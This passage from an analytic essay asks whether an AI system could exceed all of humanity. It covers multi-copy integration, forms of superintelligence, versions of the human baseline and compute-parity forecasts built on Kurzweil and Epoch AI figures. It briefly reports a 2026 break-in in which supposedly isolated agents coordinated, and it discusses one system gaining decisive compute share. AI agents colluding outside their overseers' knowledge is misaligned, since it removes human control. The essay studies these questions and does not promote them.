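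Agents with a common origin are still more likely to share goals. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind, expect fewer conflicting goals in a group of copies of one base model. But an agent's goals also depend on its instructions and accumulated memories, as Arbel and colleagues point out, so copies may develop different goals as they work.

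Identical memories don't make two copies one system either. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes a way for an agent to keep its identity while it moves between models and servers. Two copies can hold the same memories and give the same answers about who they are, but the procedure lets only one of them resume as the authorised continuation. That rule determines which copy has authority, but for capability it matters more whether the copies can read each other's notes. Copies that start with identical notes will soon have different ones unless each can see what the other writes. A million copies without such access may all make the same mistake, and each has to discover it separately.

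Machines can exchange information much faster than people. Tomašev and colleagues add that a coordinating agent could in principle deal with every other agent directly, so deep hierarchies would be unnecessary. If a human manager can supervise ten people, a million workers need six levels of management, whereas a million copies of an AI might need only one coordinator. The difference is probably smaller in practice. If every copy sent the coordinator a thousand words a day, the coordinator would have to read a billion words a day. It would probably use other copies to summarise them, which would bring back some of the hierarchy.

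Distance limits integration too, especially for fast systems. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes about a fifteenth of a second to reach the other side of the world. To a mind running a million times faster than a human one, that would feel like eighteen hours. Bostrom therefore expects very fast minds that work closely together to be housed in the same building.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) objects to drawing a boundary around a set of agents and treating them as one. Someone who deals with several agents can choose which to talk to and can ask one agent's competitor to check its work, which isn't possible with a single agent. His objection suggests a practical test, which is whether outsiders can play the parts off against each other. Disagreement inside a system doesn't divide it into several. A company's auditors criticise its accountants,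 but it is still one company because the auditors don't work for its rivals.

A common controller is the simplest way to pass this test but may not be necessary. During the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of supposedly isolated agents acted together. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which an operator can make a population of agents coordinate by improving only the links between them, such as how messages are routed. Because the agents themselves don't change, tests of individual agents would not detect this coordination. If real agents behave like this, an integrated system could appear without the release of a smarter model. The agents' ability still limits what better links can do. In the model, crude agents can sustain a coder and a reviewer but not an organisation.

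Researchers have begun to measure integration directly. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), Riedl and colleagues tested whether a group of language models provides information about future states and results that no member provides alone. They found signs of this, and concluded that groups perform well when their members share objectives and contribute different things. This is useful evidence of teamwork, but a team that exists for an hour might pass such a test as easily as a permanent organisation. To match humanity, a system has to keep working as one through projects that take years.

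Many copies of an AI can reasonably be treated as one system if they keep pursuing the same goals, if what one copy learns reaches the others in time to be useful, and if outsiders can't turn some of them against the rest. Programs built on different models can also meet these conditions. Some cases will be borderline, such as a company whose copies share research notes while serving customers with opposed interests.

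### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence is much faster than a person, and a quality superintelligence is vastly better in kind. These are close to Vinge's weakly and strongly superhuman minds, respectively, and either could be a single running program. Integration is a problem only for the third form, collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance across many general fields far exceeds that of any present system.

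Bostrom doesn't require a collective superintelligence to act as one. He imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology but a million times as many people. If one person in ten billion is a genius of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, some 700,000 such geniuses live there at once, and new technology appears very quickly. MegaEarth is a collective superintelligence although nobody directs it, and an enormous population of independent AIs could also qualify without being one system. Bostrom adds that if the members of a collective became more and more integrated, they might eventually form a single mind.

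Some tasks benefit more from a faster mind than from more minds. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times faster, but ten people searching in parallel find it only a little faster than one. Organisations also react slowly. A large shop chain responds to the theft of chewing gum no faster than the employee who notices it, because the collective thinking happened months earlier, when the company designed its procedures. The guide infers that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can do, at least as well. It considers a possible exception, that people in a group have different knowledge and approaches, but answers that one fast mind could also vary its approach over time.

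Humanity is a collective, so it is at its best on work that people can divide up and check in pieces. A system made of many copies would have similar strengths. Bostrom suspects that some problems can't be divided into parts that can be checked separately, and that no number of ordinary people could solve them. He doubts, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. If such problems matter, a quality superintelligence might exceed humanity at them even as a single mind.

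### Many services or one mind

There may never be one system to compare with humanity. Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each performing a kind of task, such as translation. Developing new services is itself a service, so AI could speed up its own development without any single agent that improves itself. Together, the services could eventually surpass people at nearly every task, while each remained one of humanity's tools and was far less capable than people who could use all the others.

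Drexler's case rests partly on a distinction between ability and goals. A translation program may need vast knowledge of the world to translate well, but its only aim is still the translation in front of it. A set of rational agents doesn't automatically have one overall goal either, because there is no standard way to add up their preferences. Agents can compete for the same job, or one can criticise another's proposals. Drexler also argues that a program that works as a fixed function, always turning the same input into the same output, can't negotiate with other programs and so can't collude with them. This argument is less reassuring now than it was in 2019, because many agents now keep notes and exchange messages. Drexler accepts that somebody could combine services into a single general agent, and that dangerous agent-like behaviour might emerge unintentionally.

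Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task people routinely do. They think it may first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents, none of which has general ability alone. For a financial report, one agent might search for news and company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trends, while a coordinating agent assigns the work and writes the summary. This arrangement saves money because most jobs don't need the most powerful model. They describe AGI of this kind as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

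The paper describes agents combining either as a firm, which acts coherently as a group, or as a market, where each agent pursues its own ends and prices coordinate the result. Under the rule given above, an AI firm is one system and an AI market isn't, even if the market produces more. The difference might be visible from outside, and the paper suggests watching for stable, densely connected groups within the network, which it calls "intelligence cores".

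The patchwork may also include people. The DeepMind paper would still call such a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks. In a comparison with humanity, however, those people's work belongs on the human side, because otherwise an AI system could exceed humanity simply by hiring people.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, three members of a Google research team go further and reject the idea of a single "titanic mind" (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with group size. Like Vinding, they credit language with letting knowledge accumulate, and they add that writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for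 longer than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what they did for the economy, so in a functional sense the accounting system was more intelligent than he was. Language models learn from the written output of this social process, and Evans et al. expect AI to continue it.

They also cite their own research on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 write something like a debate, in which several perspectives question, check and reconcile each other's claims. The researchers prompted and amplified this debate, and concluded that it, and not simply longer thinking, causes the models' advantage on hard problems. Training that rewards only correct answers also makes the models debate more. Agents can now do something similar on a larger scale by starting copies of themselves, giving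 them different subtasks and combining the results. The essay predicts that eight billion people will interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, so that intelligence grows like a city.

This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than they draw. If a model reasons better because its reasoning contains a debate, powerful AI will probably be plural internally, but it can still act as a single agent. An agent that splits into a thousand copies and merges their results would normally count as one system. The historical examples also support both readings, since writing, law and bureaucracy made it possible to run large states, which they describe as acting with collective agency. Whether one AI system dominates or millions of small ones coexist depends on who owns the models and chips and whether those owners cooperate, and the history of language has little bearing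 on that.

The network scientist Petter Holme replied in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He doubts that agents will become superintelligent together just because people can solve problems together that none could solve alone. He writes that groups also produce collective stupidity, and that academic science yields less and less for what it costs. If collective intelligence and collective stupidity now roughly cancel out, AI that has learned what humanity knows might get no further than humanity. Holme presents this as a possibility nobody has ruled out, and he asks researchers to find out which account is true before going ahead. He also warns against trusting promises of breakthroughs from people with vested interests.

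Holme also advises against arguing from analogies with human society, because commercial pressure may soon make groups of agents quite unlike groups of people. This is good advice, and it weakens his own worry as much as the hopes of Evans and colleagues. Copies that share notes and goals may avoid some of the ways people obstruct each other. They may also be stupid in ways people aren't, for example by all overlooking the same error.

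### What people keep

Tools extend the human side as copies extend the machine side. Writing for the website Edge, Bostrom counted notepads, spreadsheets and visualisation software as aids that raise people's "effective intelligence". He also listed scientific journals, peer review and the patent system among the institutions that can raise collective intelligence. A comparison with AI has to stop somewhere, and there are four natural places to do so:

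- Version A: people keep everything except computers.
- Version B: people keep computers but no AI.
- Version C: people keep every tool except the system they are being compared with, so they have all other AI.
- Version D: people keep every tool, including that system.

In every version, people keep their organisations and knowledge. The choice of version can decide whether the system exceeds humanity. Suppose that in some field humanity can do 1 unit of work a year under version A, 10 under B and 60 under C, and that the system can do 50 by itself. The system is fifty times as productive as humanity under A and five times as productive under B, but less productive under C. These figures are invented, but having more tools never reduces what humanity can do, because people can leave the extra ones unused.

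Version A is roughly the world of 1930. Version B is just as hypothetical and also requires a line between AI and other software, but that line shifts over time. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) repeats a remark attributed to the AI pioneer John McCarthy that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. Chess programs and route planners were once AI research, so a strict version B would have to exclude them.

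Version C best suits a claim about one system, because it counts every machine as part of either the system or humanity's tools, but not both. If a rival company runs an equally good model, that model is one of humanity's tools, and the system has to exceed it combined with everything else people have. The more of the world's computing power the system uses, the less is left for everyone else's AI, so its share of that power matters as well as the amount.

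Version C also needs a rule about how much time people get to adjust. If half the world's companies depended on the system and somebody switched it off overnight, the human side would do very badly for the first week. A year later, people would probably have replaced much of it with other AI. People would also do badly in their first week without electricity, but that doesn't make the power grid more capable than they are. Without time to adjust, the comparison measures dependence rather than capability.

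Under version D, the system can't come out ahead. Let S be the best result that the system can achieve on some task by itself, and H the best result that people can achieve with every tool, including the system. People can always give the system the task and hand in its answer, just as a Go player can copy a program's moves. Therefore

H ≥ S

for every task, however capable the system becomes. If H is greater than S, people still add something. If the two are equal, people add nothing. Whether people still add anything is the only question left under version D.

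The proof assumes that people can use the whole system and that it does what they ask. If it refuses, or works only for its owner, it isn't one of humanity's tools, and the comparison reverts to version C. The proof is also about the best that people could do. In practice, they might ignore a correct answer or make it worse by trying to improve it.

Versions C and D can give different answers about the same system, so contests under the two versions measure different things. Suppose the system in the earlier example improves from 50 units to 80. Under version C it now exceeds people, who manage 60, but if people and the system can do 110 units together, people still add 30. Similarly, the system was behind people at 50 units, but it would still have been very valuable if it had raised what everyone could do together from 60 units to 100.

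### What it takes to exceed people

Bostrom treats the thresholds as points on one scale. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, a machine first reaches rough parity with a human baseline, later reaches "parity with the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity", and finally goes far beyond it. Such a scale requires a single quantity that a person, a machine and a civilisation can have more or less of. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom's book never settles on such a quantity and contains three quite different conceptions of intelligence.

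Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that intelligence is not a single quantity. They define it as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Goals and environments vary widely, and an entity that does well with some may do badly with others. Giving an entity one overall score requires dividing tasks into types, deciding how much each type counts and combining the results. There is no single correct way to divide or weight the tasks. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, gives a very different figure. This is a problem for forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence, because they need a scale on which to measure that growth.

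They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, poor at others, and prone to mistakes that few people would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. People have weaknesses too. They fall for optical illusions and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, though anyone with a computer can get those digits at once. Tools fill many of the gaps in what people can do unaided, so people under version C have much more even abilities than any one person, which makes them harder to beat at everything.

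"Exceed" can mean being better at every task, better on a weighted total, or better at a few tasks that decide the outcome. The table below uses invented figures for how much each side gets done in a year, with people's output set at 100.

| Task | People with every other tool (version C) | The system |
|---|---|---|
| Proving mathematical theorems | 100 | 400 |
| Designing computer chips | 100 | 150 |
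| Repairing power lines | 100 | 20 |

If the system has to be better at every task, it doesn't exceed people, because it is much worse at repairing power lines. This standard is very strict, since one peculiar weakness is enough to fail it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rightly warn that a single bizarre failure is poor evidence about a system's general abilities. A system that did win at every task would also win on every weighted total, so their argument leaves open the possibility that a machine could clearly exceed humanity. It shows that the verdict depends on a choice of weights when each side is ahead at something.

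With equal weights, the system averages 190 against people's 100 and so exceeds them. If theorems count for 5 per cent, chip design for 15 per cent and power lines for 80 per cent, it scores 58.5 and doesn't. Even with equal weights, the result depends on the baseline. If the system's output is set at 100 for each task instead, people score 25, 67 and 500, an average of about 197, which makes them almost twice as good although neither side's output has changed. Multiplying the ratios instead of adding them avoids this dependence. The system does 4, 1.5 and 0.2 times as much as people, so the product is 1.2 and its cube root is about 1.06, which puts the system 6 per cent ahead. That method is more consistent, but it still counts theorems and power lines equally, and the tasks themselves give no reason to do so.

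The weights can depend on the purpose of the comparison. An economist might use market prices, which at least reflect what people will pay for. But the system itself would change those prices. If it made proofs almost free to produce, their price would collapse, and proofs would hardly count even if they were its greatest strength.

In a race or a conflict, a few decisive tasks may matter more than any total. The system in the table is ahead if the side with the better chip designs gets to build the next generation of AI, but people are ahead if the chips stand idle because nobody can repair the power lines. Anyone using this standard should name the decisive tasks before looking at the results, since almost any system will be ahead at something.

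Whether an AI exceeds humanity can also depend on the time limit. A mind that ran ten thousand times faster than a human one could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. It would beat people at writing one good thesis if both had a day, but not necessarily if both had ten years. A quality superintelligence could stay ahead even without a time limit, because it could solve problems that people would never solve.

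Some versions of the claim came true long ago. If all eight billion people each did one arithmetic operation per second without computers, together they would do eight billion per second. A single H100 chip does about 125,000 times as many. One chip therefore exceeds all of humanity at plain arithmetic under version A, but no machine will ever exceed humanity at any task under version D. A forecast that AI will be "smarter than all of humanity" has no definite date until the forecaster rules out one of these readings.

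## Comparing computing power

Most predictions of when AI will overtake humanity start from hardware, because it is easier to measure than intelligence. Forecasters project the growth of computing power until machines match the combined total of all human brains. The best-known calculation of this kind is in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

### Kurzweil's calculation

In AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a research group that studies AI forecasts reconstructs the argument. With figures from the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, it runs as follows:

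1. One human brain does about 10^16 calculations per second. Ten billion brains, a rounded-up humanity, do 10^26.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
3. By 2030 the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, so each year's new machines will add at least 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all living people have.
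4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second. Each year's new machines will then add 10^35, a billion times as much as all living people have.

Kurzweil reserved the term "Singularity" for the billionfold excess he expected in the mid-2040s. He did not apply it to the third step because he thought the events of the early 2030s would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. People who expect AI to match all human brains around 2030 therefore can't cite him as expecting a Singularity then.

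AI Impacts finds it unclear why a billionfold excess should transform human life when parity would not. The factor looks like a by-product of round numbers. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the factor appears in whatever year $1,000 buys as much computing power as all human brains have. The date is also less firm than it looks, because the curve Kurzweil fits to twentieth-century data in his appendix reaches 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 in about 2049. For 2045 it gives 2.4 × 10^24, so a trillion dollars would buy about 24 million times humanity's computing power.

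Another of AI Impacts' criticisms is that Kurzweil compares the wrong quantities. He sets the machines that factories make in one year against all the brains in existence, when he should count all the machines in existence too. AI Impacts suspects that this matters little, and it is right. If production grows 2.5-fold each year, roughly its recent rate, everything ever produced adds up to

1 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5² + … ≈ 1.67

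times the latest year's output. Counting the whole stock brings parity forward by about half a year.

The software problem is more serious. Kurzweil wrote that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", and he expected the software to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scanners and the size of the databases holding their results were both doubling every year, and he thought working models of brain regions would soon follow. AI Impacts objects that he never turns this into a number of years, so nobody can check whether the software would be ready when the hardware was. Critics such as Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, disagreed with him mainly about software. Developers later built language models by training on text, with little help from brain scans. Kurzweil therefore seems right that software would come, but we can't use his trend in scanning to predict how good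 it will be in any given year.

### What a brain's worth of computing costs

Kurzweil also predicted in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain, 10^16 calculations per second, around 2023. Ten H100s, a leading AI chip that year, could do 10^16 operations per second at 16-bit precision. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, an H100 cost about $25,000, so that much computing power cost about $250,000, or 250 times what Kurzweil expected.

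A more generous comparison still leaves a large gap. The H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which halves the cost of matching one brain to around $125,000. Google's TPU v6e, which appears in Epoch's sales data from 2024, does 93 per cent as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100 and cost Google about $4,100 per chip. At that price, which is close to what the chip costs to make, the chips needed to match one brain cost about $22,000, excluding servers and buildings.

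Kurzweil expected faster progress because of a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W and that computers help people to learn how to build better ones, so that W grows at a rate proportional to V:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, which gives W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

This is ordinary exponential growth. He then let the resources devoted to computing grow exponentially as well, as c₃e^(c₄t), and made the growth of knowledge proportional to those resources too. The solution becomes

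W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)),

in which the growth rate itself keeps growing. Kurzweil considered equations that make knowledge infinite on a fixed date but set them aside, because matter and energy appear to be finite. His Singularity is therefore not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

In 2005 the historical record seemed to fit Kurzweil's projection. By his account, computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the time he wrote. The fitted curve has it more than doubling every year by 2023. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports slower growth, with performance per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. A 250-fold shortfall is about eight doublings, so on that trend computing power would reach the level Kurzweil projected for 2023 in the early 2040s.

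He did better on spending. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). He expected the world to take several years longer to spend that much on computing of all kinds. But the money buys much less computing power than he thought. If prices follow Epoch's trend, a trillion dollars' worth of chips in 2032 will do about 6 × 10^23 operations per second, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 he needed.

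### The sum with current figures

Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 calculations per second was for reproducing what each region of the brain does. He estimated that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take 10^19, based on 10^11 neurons, 10^3 connections per neuron, 10^2 signals per second and 10^3 calculations per signal. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) reports in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that several methods point to between 10^15 and 10^16. One counts neurons and synapses, another extrapolates from simulations of tiny parts of the brain, and a third compares speech-recognition programs with the part of the brain that handles hearing. Hutter cites Kurzweil's book for these figures, so they are not independent support for Kurzweil's estimate.

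Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy gives a wider range, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, centred near 10^15. These figures are estimates of the computing power a machine would need to do the brain's work, since the brain itself doesn't do floating-point arithmetic. At the central value, one H100 matches one brain.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put all the AI chips sold by then at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an analysis Epoch published in June, gives a newer figure of 20.2 million in operation on 31 March 2026. At the central value, those chips had the computing power of about 20 million people. At Carlsmith's low value they matched two billion people, and at his high value about 200,000.

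Epoch AI publishes growth figures for both new and total computing power. The computing power that chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The total stock has grown somewhat faster, and it tripled in 2025. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. At that rate, a stock that starts at 15 million H100-equivalents would match the brains of 8.2 billion people in about 2, 7 or 12 years, using Carlsmith's low, central and high values for the brain. The table starts from the newer total of 20.2 million and shows the year in which the world's AI chips would match all human brains.

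| Computing power of one brain (FLOP/s) | All 8.2 billion brains (FLOP/s) | Chips double yearly | Chips grow 2.5-fold yearly | Chips triple yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Carlsmith, low) | 8.2 × 10^22 | 2028 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith, central) | 8.2 × 10^24 | 2034 | 2032 | 2031 |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 8.2 × 10^25 | 2038 | 2035 | 2033 |
| 10^17 (Carlsmith, high) | 8.2 × 10^26 | 2041 | 2037 | 2035 |

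Kurzweil's higher figure of 10^19 would move the date to 2042 if chips grow 2.5-fold a year.

The brain's computing power is by far the largest source of uncertainty. Carlsmith's range for it spans a factor of 10,000, equivalent to ten years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. Uncertainty about the chips is much smaller. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates 90 per cent intervals that span about a factor of two, or nine months of growth. The table uses the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the chip's 8-bit speed as 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, about double the 16-bit figure. Using the 8-bit figure would bring every date forward by about nine months.

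All these growth rates are far below the tenfold a year that Musk claimed in 2024. His current date of 2030 or 2031 for AI surpassing all people falls between the low and central estimates, so it is a reasonable guess about when all AI chips might match all brains. It is much less useful for predicting when one system will exceed people who have the other chips.

### Power and money

Power use can be compared without knowing how many calculations a brain does. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so 8.2 billion brains use about 164 gigawatts (GW). The chips in Epoch AI's January count would draw over 10 GW at full power, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much as the chips inside it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's total consumption in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's.

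Epoch AI lists 99 large sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, and estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026. If the other 54 per cent needs power in proportion, the worldwide total is roughly 44 GW, a little over a quarter of what all human brains use. The coverage could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent, so the total might be between 26 and 68 GW. Data centres also use only 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, because machines stand idle or need maintenance.

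Whether chips are less energy-efficient than brains also depends on how much computation a brain does. An H100 draws 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, about as many as the chip, it is 35 times as efficient. If it does only 10^13, the chip does as much computation as 100 brains and is nearly three times as efficient.

Reaching parity in 2032, the central date, would also require just over 1,000 GW of power, about six times what all human brains use and 200 times the average consumption of New York City. Parity would take 8.2 billion H100-equivalents. The chips in the January count averaged about 670 watts per H100-equivalent, and Epoch finds that leading chips become about 40 per cent more efficient each year. If the average improved at that rate for seven years, it would fall to about 63 watts, and the chips would draw roughly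 520 GW. Cooling and other overheads would account for the rest.

Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a data centre at $30 billion per gigawatt, including chips. A thousand gigawatts would cost about $31 trillion, and companies would have to spend nearly half of that in the final year. That year's spending would be about fourteen times the 2026 level, which is already almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Epoch AI doubts that spending can keep growing so fast unless AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Without that speed-up, 2032 is too early for parity at the central value. Parity at the low value would take only 82 million H100-equivalents, about four times the stock of March 2026, and the industry could plausibly have those by 2028.

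### Adding tools and one owner

All these dates compare every AI chip with people who have none, as in version B of the human side. Under version C, people keep all the AI that isn't part of the system. The condition the system must then meet is an original derivation that takes only a few lines of algebra.

Let B be the computing power of all human brains, M that of all machines, and s the share of M that belongs to the system. The system has sM. The human side has its brains and the rest of the machines, or B + (1 − s)M. The system has more computing power if

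sM > B + (1 − s)M.

Adding sM to both sides and dividing by 2M gives

s > (1 + B/M)/2.

As long as brains have at least as much computing power as machines, B/M is 1 or more and the system would need more than 100 per cent of machine computing power. Even a monopoly on chips could therefore be enough only once machines overtake brains. When machines have twice the computing power of brains, the system needs more than 75 per cent of the machines' total. At ten times, it needs more than 55 per cent, and at a hundred times, more than 50.5 per cent. Growth in M alone is never enough, because people's other machines grow too and the system always needs more than half of all machine computing power.

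No developer is close to having more computing power than the rest of the world combined. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. About 16 million were probably in operation worldwide at the time, so OpenAI had roughly 11 per cent. If chips take six months rather than three to come into use after sale, the world total was nearer 12 million and OpenAI's share about 15 per cent. Google DeepMind came next with 1.58 million, followed by Anthropic with 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory with just under a million and SpaceXAI with 615,000. Together, the five had about 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of 16 million. Even if they had merged into one system and met every other condition, they would probably still have fallen short.

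Even 11 per cent overstates what one OpenAI system could use. About half of the company's computing in 2025 went to serving customers, and copies that work for customers with opposed interests don't form one system. The other half went to research and training, which includes many separate experiments. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch estimates that including this computing would raise OpenAI's total by around 25 per cent, but it belongs on the human side because OpenAI doesn't control those machines.

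Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024. If these five companies pooled all of it in one integrated system, that system would meet the condition once machines had about 2.4 times the computing power of brains. At the central value and 2.5-fold annual growth, that would happen about a year after parity. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent most of it from companies like these, and a system that runs on rented chips can lose them when the owner ends the contract.

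M should include every computer, including phones, laptops and ordinary servers. Epoch counts only dedicated AI chips from the largest designers. Adding the rest would reduce any AI system's share.

As M grows, B matters less. If machines have a hundred times the computing power of brains and the two sides are about equal, brains contribute only about 2 per cent of the human side's computing power. Hutter expects something similar for a person who extends their brain with technology. The biological part can't grow much, so any explosion would take place in the artificial part, until the brain became superfluous. On this view, the human side could stay ahead on computing power while people did hardly any of its thinking. It would then matter a great deal whether the machines on the human side did what people wanted.

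### What operations per second leave out

The share condition treats every operation as equally useful, wherever it takes place. Better algorithms break this assumption, and the formula can allow for them. Suppose the system gets q times as much done per operation as brains and other machines do. The condition becomes

s > (1 + B/M)/(1 + q).

If q is 3 and brains are negligible, a quarter of all machine computing is enough. OpenAI's 11 per cent would be enough if q were above 8. So a system doesn't need half of all computing if its software is much better than everyone else's.

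An eightfold advantage would be hard to keep. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, was six or seven months behind the closed models on its index of hacking ability. If that gap were typical, the leader could stay eightfold ahead only if software became eight times as efficient every seven months, or about 35 times every year. People would also have rival companies' closed models, which may be closer behind. A sudden discovery, kept secret, could still produce such a lead for a while.

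A chip that is fast at arithmetic can still spend much of its time waiting for data. When a chip runs a language model, it has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each piece of text it produces, and chips that share a large model have to exchange results. In November 2026 Epoch published an Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes as comparing hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Inference means running a trained model. Using this index and its sales data, Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

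A count of H100-equivalents thus missed a good part of one year's growth in what the hardware could do. If useful capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the central date for parity would move from late 2032 to early 2030. This is not a reliable forecast, because the finding covers a single year, when chip makers were adapting their products to agents, and some of those gains may be possible only once. No one has estimated the brain's capacity in the same units either, so the index can show that capacity is growing faster than the arithmetic suggests, but not how far it is from matching people. The finding also covers only hardware, and improvements in the models add to these gains.

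The human total also assumes that all brain activity counts. It includes infants and people who are asleep, and much of a working adult's brain activity goes into seeing, balancing and keeping the body alive. If only a fifth of all brain activity goes into work that a machine might compete with, parity comes nearly two years sooner. Kurzweil favoured machines partly because they can run at peak capacity all the time. AI Impacts replies that having some advantages doesn't show that a machine is better overall. Data centres that use 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity also suggest that machines have idle time.

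Comparing computing power leaves out data and access to the world. Doubling the number of chips doesn't double the amount of human writing that models can learn from, or reveal the result of a drug trial that nobody has run. Under version C, the human side also has the hospitals, the patients and most of the people who maintain the power lines. A system with 60 per cent of all computing power could still depend on the human side for facts and physical work, while the human side could use its 40 per cent to plan which experiments to do next.

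Hutter identifies a more basic gap between speed and intelligence. He calls a rapid increase in computing resources a speed explosion, and a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level an intelligence explosion. Whether anyone would notice an intelligence explosion depends on what speeds up. Hutter imagines a society of simulated people inside a computer. If the computer runs everything in their world a thousand times faster, they notice nothing, because their clocks and colleagues have sped up just as much. People outside see the society get through a thousand years of history in one year and soon can't follow it, even though each simulated person is exactly as clever as before.

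The extra computing could instead go into larger or better minds, and the society might then make discoveries that the original one could never make, however much time it had. Total operations per second can be the same in both cases. Hutter also distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers of the same kind. Chip makers are now doing both. An inward explosion might only baffle outsiders, but in an outward one they would have to compete with the machines for resources, even if each machine was no cleverer than they were.

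## Estimating how the abilities of many minds combine

A system that ran most of the world's AI chips could still get less done than everyone else, because it can use that computing power only through the work of its copies, which can waste each other's effort just as people can. Neither side's capability is the sum of what its members could do separately. Each may fall short of that sum or exceed it, and the difference may not be the same for both.

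### Duplication, communication and waiting

If we double all workers, machines and land, we can make at least twice as many goods, because we can duplicate everything we did before. Phil Trammell points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the progress. Two teams that write the same paper achieve little more than one, since everybody can use an idea once somebody has had it. Extra researchers help only if they find different useful things to do.

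People who work together also have to tell each other what they are doing. Fred Brooks, who managed a large software project at IBM in the 1960s, made this problem famous in his book *The Mythical Man-Month*. If everybody has to talk to everybody else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of 8 has 28 pairs and a team of 80 has 3,160. Managers reduce the number of conversations, but the remaining ones still take time. Kosoy, commenting on Sotala, thinks that communication and coordination limit society so strongly that its abilities grow much more slowly than its population, and that a single AI much more intelligent than all of humanity would therefore be less surprising than it sounds.

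Some steps have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell imagines a factory that makes robots and wants to make them faster. However many of today's engineers join the team, its productivity won't have doubled ten minutes later, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again. Suppose a project takes one person twelve months, and three of those months consist of tests that must follow one another. With N people who share the rest perfectly, it takes

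3 + 9/N months.

Ten people finish in 3.9 months and a million people in just over three, so no team can be more than four times as fast as one person.

Specialisation can let a group produce far more than its members would separately. In 1776 Adam Smith described a workshop where ten men divided the steps of pin-making and made some 48,000 pins a day, although a man working alone might not have made twenty. Copies of an AI model can also divide work, but they probably gain less by specialising. People specialise partly because nobody has time to learn more than a few trades, whereas every copy starts with whatever the model has learned about all of them.

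### The usual formula

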